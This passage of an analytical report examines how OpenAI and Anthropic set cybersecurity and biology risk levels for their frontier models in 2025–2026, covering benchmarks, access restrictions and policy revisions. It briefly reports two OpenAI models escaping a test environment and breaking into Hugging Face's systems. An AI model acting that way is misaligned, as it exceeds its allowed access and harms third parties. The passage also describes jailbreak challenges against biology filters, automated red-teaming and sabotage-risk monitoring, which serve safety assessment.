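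OpenAI explained this decision better than its 2025 biology decisions. It named three tests and said that a High model would have to pass all of them, although passing would not prove that a model was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Exploit a weakness to recover a hidden text | About the same | About the same |
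| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete an attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

Only the Cyber Range result changed much. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, including three that no earlier model in the comparison had passed. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, but OpenAI had since repaired an unintended weakness in that scenario.

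A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds in just one of 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that a model can succeed reliably. Four of the scenarios were new. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the 11 older ones, only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it was not consistent enough, which the company tests with CVE-Bench. If the model fell short on that test, the cut-off was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so a difference of about three attempts out of 102 may have decided whether the model passed.

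In tests the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did about equally well at finding flaws and evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model without the label, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three areas. Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, so the comparison is rough.

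GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High designation "a conservative deployment posture", which fits these results well.

The label restricted users only slightly. Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced abilities by default. OpenAI monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity.

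### From High to Critical

OpenAI gave the same label to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models. The label had been a precaution five months earlier, but by July OpenAI was more certain. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models "do reach our High threshold" and that OpenAI had important evidence that the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, had High capability too.

The models had also improved a great deal under the same High label. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards also blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, although the required level was still High.

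A model reaches Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. To rule this out for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack.

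Its successor, Astra, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. OpenAI declared it Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Experts gave Astra a goal, standard tools and the source code of a widely used browser, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

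These trials are much closer to the ability named in the threshold than exam questions would be. A company can safely let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory, but it cannot ask novices to build a biological weapon. This is probably part of why Astra's cybersecurity designation is a finding, while OpenAI still treats the same model as High in biology as a precaution.

There is still some room for doubt, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes expert trials on two. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI is withholding the product names while the flaws may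 still be unpatched.

Although Astra reached the highest level, OpenAI released it broadly after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. It thought this ability would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had access to the model.

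In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy still had no cybersecurity threshold after Anthropic rewrote it in February. Anthropic's conclusions under the policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it reports the hacking results in a separate part of the system card.

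Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers its policy covered. It described the model's profile for known chemical and biological weapons as "effectively similar" to that of earlier models for the purposes of its risk assessment. These policy conclusions alone did little to explain why the company was keeping the model from the public.

The gap may exist because Anthropic's policy is about the most extreme harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks fall far short of that. But OpenAI also reserves its levels for severe harm, and it includes cybersecurity because a large enough attack could cause such harm.

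A critic could say that the policy failed to cover the danger that worried Anthropic most. In the company's defence, a policy sets a minimum, and Anthropic went well beyond it. But the restriction depended on Anthropic's discretion. Because the policy had no cybersecurity threshold, outsiders had no written rule for when the company had to impose such a restriction or could lift it.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

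Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the test can no longer measure further progress. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, scored 67%.

The difference was larger when Anthropic asked the models to turn known Firefox bugs into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, almost all its successes relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

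The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

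The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Another outside tester, whose results Anthropic summarises, found that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

### Seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws

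The broadest outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together.

For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model this capable would have arrived in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

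Some of the index's scores come from the companies' own reports, so it is not fully independent of them. One of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview improved most is Anthropic's. But the model also made large gains on the AI Security Institute's simulations and on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the result does not depend only on Anthropic's figures.

Epoch AI also clarified that some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger one. In its first evaluation, the Institute reported that the model could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial system. The partners' version later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

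The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were probably searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

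Some evidence suggests that it would have. The start-up AISLE claims even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

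Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter a lot, because people have to check what the model reports.

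### A large jump without a new level

In 2025, GPT-5 received a High label in biology although it scored about the same as o3, which had no such label. Mythos Preview's formal level, by contrast, did not change, although the model was far more capable than its predecessor and Anthropic restricted it more than any of the labelled models.

| Model | Cybersecurity level | Access at release |
|---|---|---|
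| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | General, with monitoring |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None in the policy | Selected partners only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | General, with stronger filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | General, with advanced security work limited at first |

Mythos Preview's missing level does not mean it was the weakest of the four models. In the AI Security Institute's network simulation, it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and no more than 16 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

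Mythos Preview would very probably have been rated High under OpenAI's rules. Ruling out Critical might also have been hard, because Anthropic's account of unaided attacks on major browsers and operating systems resembles the evidence OpenAI later gave for Astra. The two companies tested different targets in different ways, so nobody can say whether Mythos Preview would have reached the Critical threshold.

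The level also does not predict how tightly a company restricts a model, partly because companies can restrict different things. OpenAI let most people use its models but blocked some requests. Anthropic chose its users and monitored them without blocking their requests, so that defenders could work freely. Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted for a general release.

By June 2026, Anthropic had released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 is available without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners.

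In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the Institute's 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, more than twice as often as Mythos Preview in its first evaluation, and OpenAI released it generally with filters. Anthropic looks especially cautious by comparison, but OpenAI made its decision three months later, after putting a lot of work into its safeguards. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was also stronger than the one first evaluated. The same result might have justified a tighter restriction in April than in July.

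### Was the restriction publicity?

Some people suspected that Anthropic was advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic did not doubt all the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much help the model had from people. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarming video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on the question.

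The complaint about access was reasonable in April, when most researchers had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners reported. The partners were not ideal sources either, since they were receiving free use of the model. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the public evidence clearly supports only the claim about exploiting them.

The outside tests make it hard to believe that Anthropic made up the danger. The AI Security Institute found a clear improvement even in what seems to have been the weaker version. Epoch AI investigated the charge of hype and concluded that the abilities were real. It also concluded that if they became widely available, people would probably have to fix software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic had also published results that made the model look less impressive, including its failures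 in outside tests and its reliance on two Firefox bugs.

No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, but this is only weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without filters. GPT-5.5 had the High label and the safeguards that came with it. It matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, but several of those were close to their maximum score, which hides differences between strong models, and some of the comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview.

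None of this reveals Anthropic's motives, and a company can hold back a dangerous model and also welcome the attention. Internal records from before the announcement would be better evidence, particularly if they showed what test results or safeguards would have led Anthropic to make the model generally available in April.

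## Anthropic's revised thresholds and risk reports, 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February. That version gave AI Safety Levels a much smaller role. Anthropic reworded two of its capability thresholds between April and July. In August, although the models had not changed, it also revised its assessment of how much risk they had posed in February.

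### What is left of AI Safety Levels

In version 3.0, Anthropic uses the term "ASL" only for protections it maintains for existing models. ASL-3 still refers to the filters against biological weapons, the access controls and the security measures that it introduced with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" them. It no longer plans to list ASL-4 controls for more capable models. A new Claude model may therefore have the same ASL-3 protection level as Opus 4 despite being far more capable.

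Anthropic explained that lists of specific controls had proved too rigid for abilities that models do not have yet. It also could not say in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, a problem it had already faced with Opus 4. For future thresholds, Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

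Competition was the other reason for the rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It still commits to delays in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

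Version 3.0 also dropped the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as over a threshold when the evidence is inconclusive, and did not replace it with another default. It only requires the company to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

That discussion now appears in Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. For each danger, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, using terms such as "low" or "very low". Like xAI's rating of Grok 4, these estimates depend on the safeguards as well as the models' capabilities.

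### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two old thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. For any model above this threshold, the company had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

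Anthropic determined on 10 February that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In November 2025, it had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic therefore produced much the same kind of document that crossing the threshold would have required, even though it concluded that the model had not crossed it. In biology, similar doubts about Opus 4 had led Anthropic to assign a higher level. The practical difference was probably small this time, but someone comparing only the two verdicts would think Anthropic was much surer about Opus 4.6 than it was.

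Version 3.0 removed the difficult threshold. The remaining threshold for automated research covers models that can replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers, which is a much higher bar than entry-level work. Anthropic also added a fairly low threshold for sabotage, so the change was not simply a retreat. The sabotage threshold applies once AI systems have enough access and ability to make serious sabotage plausible, and Anthropic has to assess it regularly in its Risk Reports.

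The first Risk Report, also from February, rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed that section with access to some non-public material, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. The rating could still be correct, but the new policy is supposed to rely on the argument for it.

### How the thresholds changed

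| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. |
| Damage the novel weapons could do | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
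| Automated AI research | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation. |

Version 3.3, dated 26 May, introduced the new wording on weapons. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

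Suppose such a team needs expert work at four stages: designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it. A model matches a leading specialist at three of these but gives unreliable advice on formulation. This is significant help, so if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19, the model has crossed the February threshold. With the same test results, it has not crossed the May threshold, because the team still has to find a specialist in formulation.

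A model could also cross the new threshold without crossing the old one, if it could handle all four stages but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. For current models, the stricter requirement for how much the model must help probably matters more than the looser requirement for damage, since models tend to be good at some parts of the work and poor at others.

The rewording may have affected an actual verdict. In its 14 August Risk Report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The models might not have met the old threshold either, since Anthropic said only that they "may" provide this uplift and the old February wording required more destructive weapons. But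 concluding that they did not meet it would have been considerably harder to defend.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only models that can replace scarce experts. A model could make a dangerous team faster or more likely to succeed without replacing anyone. Anthropic could reply that a threshold should mark the point where a model removes a barrier, and that almost any useful model offers some help below that point.

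Anthropic would not have saved much by moving the threshold to avoid obligations. Crossing it commits the company to extending protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers on how to detect them. The new wording seems to have changed Anthropic's reporting more than its actions. According to the technology site gentic.news, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and introduced protective measures in response to both.

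Anthropic later reached the same negative conclusion about novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that the case relied mostly on exercises in which people probed the model for help. The model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such exercises are more relevant than a written test to whether a model can replace a specialist, but their results depend heavily on who the testers are and how hard they try.

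### When does AI progress count as doubled?

Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research twice. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling how fast AI improves or doubling how productive researchers are. In version 3.1 (2 April), Anthropic specified that it meant how fast AI improves. Doubling productivity would be easier, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

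In version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic decided that a large speedup in research from AI tools would not count if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress constant.

In its own example of the baseline, computation grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If progress without AI tools had slowed to threefold a year and the tools brought it back to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace without them, since 9 is 3 × 3. But the threshold also requires double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly, so progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

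Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which constant progress gives no strong reason to expect. This is sensible for an alarm, but AI could be doing a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company reported that its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Even doubling its research speed would not by itself have crossed the threshold, for the reason Anthropic had given in April.

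The August report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The same problem had arisen with Opus 4.6 six months earlier. Anthropic had also not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

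### The missing biology filters

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from known and novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also continued to act as though its models could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons. So for this threshold, Anthropic still followed its old rule about inconclusive evidence in practice, although its policy no longer contained it.

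The same report revealed a serious gap in the protections. The biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models from May 2025, when the company first used the ASL-3 filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

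The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

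- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safety.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That seems plausible, though the search could have missed dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

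The February report did not cover these platforms. After learning that people had been using the models without the expected filters, Anthropic retroactively changed its verdict for February from "very low" to "low". The change did not reflect any new information about what the models could do. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

The discovery also complicates the meaning of ASL-3, because for eleven months the protections the label described did not cover about 50,000 users. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to replace the usual filters with access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. That exception would be hard to apply here, since the vetting was often weak and the logging was off.

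In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of confirming the problem.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This increase was the same size as the other, but it was mostly a precaution rather than a response to a discovered failure in the safeguards. Anthropic cited recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests and chose the higher rating because it was uncertain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people at the company had disagreed about the change, according to a review of the section that Anthropic had Claude write and then published.

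Mowshowitz was grateful for the report despite some alarming contents. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. This is a fair point about comparing companies, because a company that looked less carefully for such mistakes, or did not disclose them, could have published a better verdict.

### Looser biology filters for Claude Fable 5

A week before the report, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. When the safeguards detect a risky request, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 5. At launch, the system passed on almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms or laboratory results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change reduced these "fallbacks" by about 85%.

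Anthropic made the change by rewriting the rules its filters use to separate permitted from restricted content, citing the number of false alarms. The company's view of Fable 5's ability did not change. It said its tests had found that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

An 85% fall in fallbacks could weaken the protection or leave it unchanged, depending on which requests the filters now let through. If 1,000 biology requests used to trigger the filters and only 10 of them were dangerous, Anthropic could let 850 harmless ones through and still stop all 10. If three of those 850 were dangerous, the protection would be weaker, but the fall would still be 85%. Anthropic kept restrictions on work with obvious harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, which suggests that it was aiming to let through only harmless requests.

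Attacks on the filters would provide better evidence. Between April and September, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with people seeking rewards for finding weaknesses in its biology filters. Anthropic reported in its October *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. This should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but outsiders cannot tell from these results how many remain or whether the August change added any.

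### Developments since August

The October roadmap shows how easily Anthropic's terms become inconsistent across documents. Anthropic's most powerful models still have "ASL-3 protections", and the roadmap describes them as models "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic training make such weapons. In 2025, Anthropic had only been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had this ability. The Mythos 5 verdict suggests that the company has since become more certain, but in August it was still only acting as though its models had the ability. The roadmap also used the February wording for novel weapons, nearly five months after Anthropic had replaced it in the policy.

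In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short item on a Swedish news site, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll does not name the part, but it mentions criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the threshold for automated research is a plausible guess. If so, the August verdict on research is already out of date. Anthropic had written in its roadmap that its systems might plausibly reach that level of automation as soon as early 2027.

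On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic did not need to declare a new level to do this, because it had stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

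## Caution, incentives and burden of proof as explanations

A company that declares a high risk level may have seen a real jump in what its model can do. It may also be guarding against a mistake, responding to commercial or political incentives, or following its policy's rule for inconclusive evidence. All four explanations can be true of a single decision, but each would produce a different pattern across many decisions.

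If capability gains explain the labels, a newly labelled model should be clearly better at dangerous tasks than the last unlabelled one, and models with similar results should have similar labels.

If caution explains the designations, companies will label models whose danger is merely plausible, especially when a mistake would be hard to undo. They should therefore be quickest to label open-weight models, which they cannot recall after release.

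If incentives explain the designations, we would expect companies to apply labels when doing so burdens them little or helps them, and to leave them off when they would stop a valuable release.

Under a burden-of-proof rule, a company would apply a risk label whenever its tests failed to rule out the dangerous ability, whatever its executives thought of the risk. If the company drops the rule, labels based on inconclusive evidence should become rarer.

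In the table, "yes" means that the explanation would have predicted the decision. A dash means that the company's policy had no default for inconclusive evidence, so there was no rule to test.

| Decision | Capability gain | Caution | Incentives | Burden-of-proof rule | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Caution and rule, equally |
| Claude Sonnet 4: ASL-2 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Capability gain |
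| ChatGPT Agent: High | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | Caution |
| GPT-5: High | No | Yes | Yes | – | Caution and incentives, equally |
| gpt-oss-120b: below High | Yes | No | Yes | – | Capability gain and incentives, equally |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: High | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | Caution |
| Claude Opus 5: treated as able to help with known weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Caution and incentives, equally |
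| GPT-6 Astra: Critical | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | Capability gain |

Grok 4 and Claude Mythos Preview are not in the table because their developers' policies had no threshold for the relevant danger. All four explanations apply only where a policy has such a threshold.

The burden-of-proof rule explains the designations less well than Anthropic's 2025 policy would suggest. Only two decisions test it, and Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 although it scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks. Anthropic could fairly reply that the rule applies to the evidence as a whole, but then outsiders cannot tell when it applies. Anthropic had removed the rule by the time of Opus 5, yet it still did not give that model the benefit of the doubt.

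For Opus 4, caution and the rule would both lead to the same designation, and no public evidence shows which explains it. Capability alone is a poor explanation. The month Opus 4 was released, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the possibility of AI helping individuals make and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

Caution does not explain the risk designation of gpt-oss, the case where it should be the strongest explanation. OpenAI tested the model carefully but did not apply the same caution when deciding its designation.

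A weakness of explaining designations by incentives is that companies have incentives both for and against a designation, so someone who knows the decision can nearly always find an incentive that fits it. Looking at particular benefits and drawbacks is more useful.

### What a high label costs

After OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it described the extra computing power and training delays its precautions involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the 20% overhead of its new monitoring applies only to the inference (the running of a trained model) that it monitors. A company that monitored 30% of its inference would therefore need about 6% more computing power for inference overall. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest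 planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

Only part of this burden came from the label. OpenAI was also tightening its security because two of its models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It also requires monitoring when any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The doubt about Astra extended this monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI has not published how much of the total burden came from the breach and how much from the label.

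When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the resources this requires only as "significant compute cost".

Safeguards can also interrupt customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the flagged action. If a developer is running the task through the API, the task stops.

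Anthropic had to make a similar trade-off with its biology filters in 2025. In a public challenge, 339 people got past its earlier chemical weapons filters on one question, but only four did so on all eight. The filters Anthropic put into production were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that these changes might make them less robust. It also manually vets customers with a legitimate need to use a model without the filters.

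In the same report, Anthropic rejected a stricter reading of its own standard, partly because it would entail "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Costs can therefore affect both whether a company declares a label and how much protection the label brings.

Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees, or 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000, though some of them would have worked on security anyway. A company that was not ready for the label faced much more serious consequences. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training equally capable models until the security was in place and, in the worst case, delete the model's weights.

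If incentives drive the labels, companies should apply them soon after safeguards are ready, and OpenAI did label ChatGPT Agent a month after describing the safeguards it was building. But a company that honestly expected a dangerous model would also build safeguards first and apply the label when the model arrived, so the timing fits both explanations equally well.

### Headlines, praise and practice

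The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, Fortune reported in a headline that the product had "the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". In the article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the High label means the model can provide meaningful help to novices. Several paragraphs later, Nolan cited Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company had no definitive evidence of this.

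Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more careful in its text than in its headline, stating only that the model "might" raise the risk. Someone who read only the two headlines would probably have taken the label for a test result.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added to the alarm by writing that "the risk is very real" and that models no longer provide only what people could find by searching. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how scarce the knowledge and laboratory skills are. Without safeguards, Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge. Barak wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

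These statements make a decent argument for precaution. They also make OpenAI look responsible and describe its new product as close to a subject expert. The same headline might put off a school and attract a biotech company. Without sales figures or internal forecasts, it is hard to say whether OpenAI expected the publicity to help or hurt.

Praise is easier to document. In its article on Agent, the Nuclear Threat Initiative presented OpenAI as an example for the industry, and such praise has some value to a company that expects regulation.

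The benefit of practice is different because OpenAI openly gave it as its main reason for labelling GPT-5. Anthropic had likewise wanted to find faults in its ASL-3 safeguards before it had to rely on them. Practice serves the company and also makes later models safer, so it is equally consistent with caution and self-interest.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

On the Core Memory podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear-based marketing for Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman knows the business well but runs one of Anthropic's main competitors. His accusation also concerns a warning rather than a formal risk label, since Anthropic had no cybersecurity level to declare. Evidently, a company doesn't need a formal level to get a frightening headline if it wants one.

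Altman had publicised a label too, writing in February that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI claimed less in the model's system card, where it said it was treating the model as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Perhaps Altman was just being brief, but his wording made the model sound more powerful.

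The main reply to the charge about Mythos is that outside tests supported the warning, at least for exploiting known flaws.

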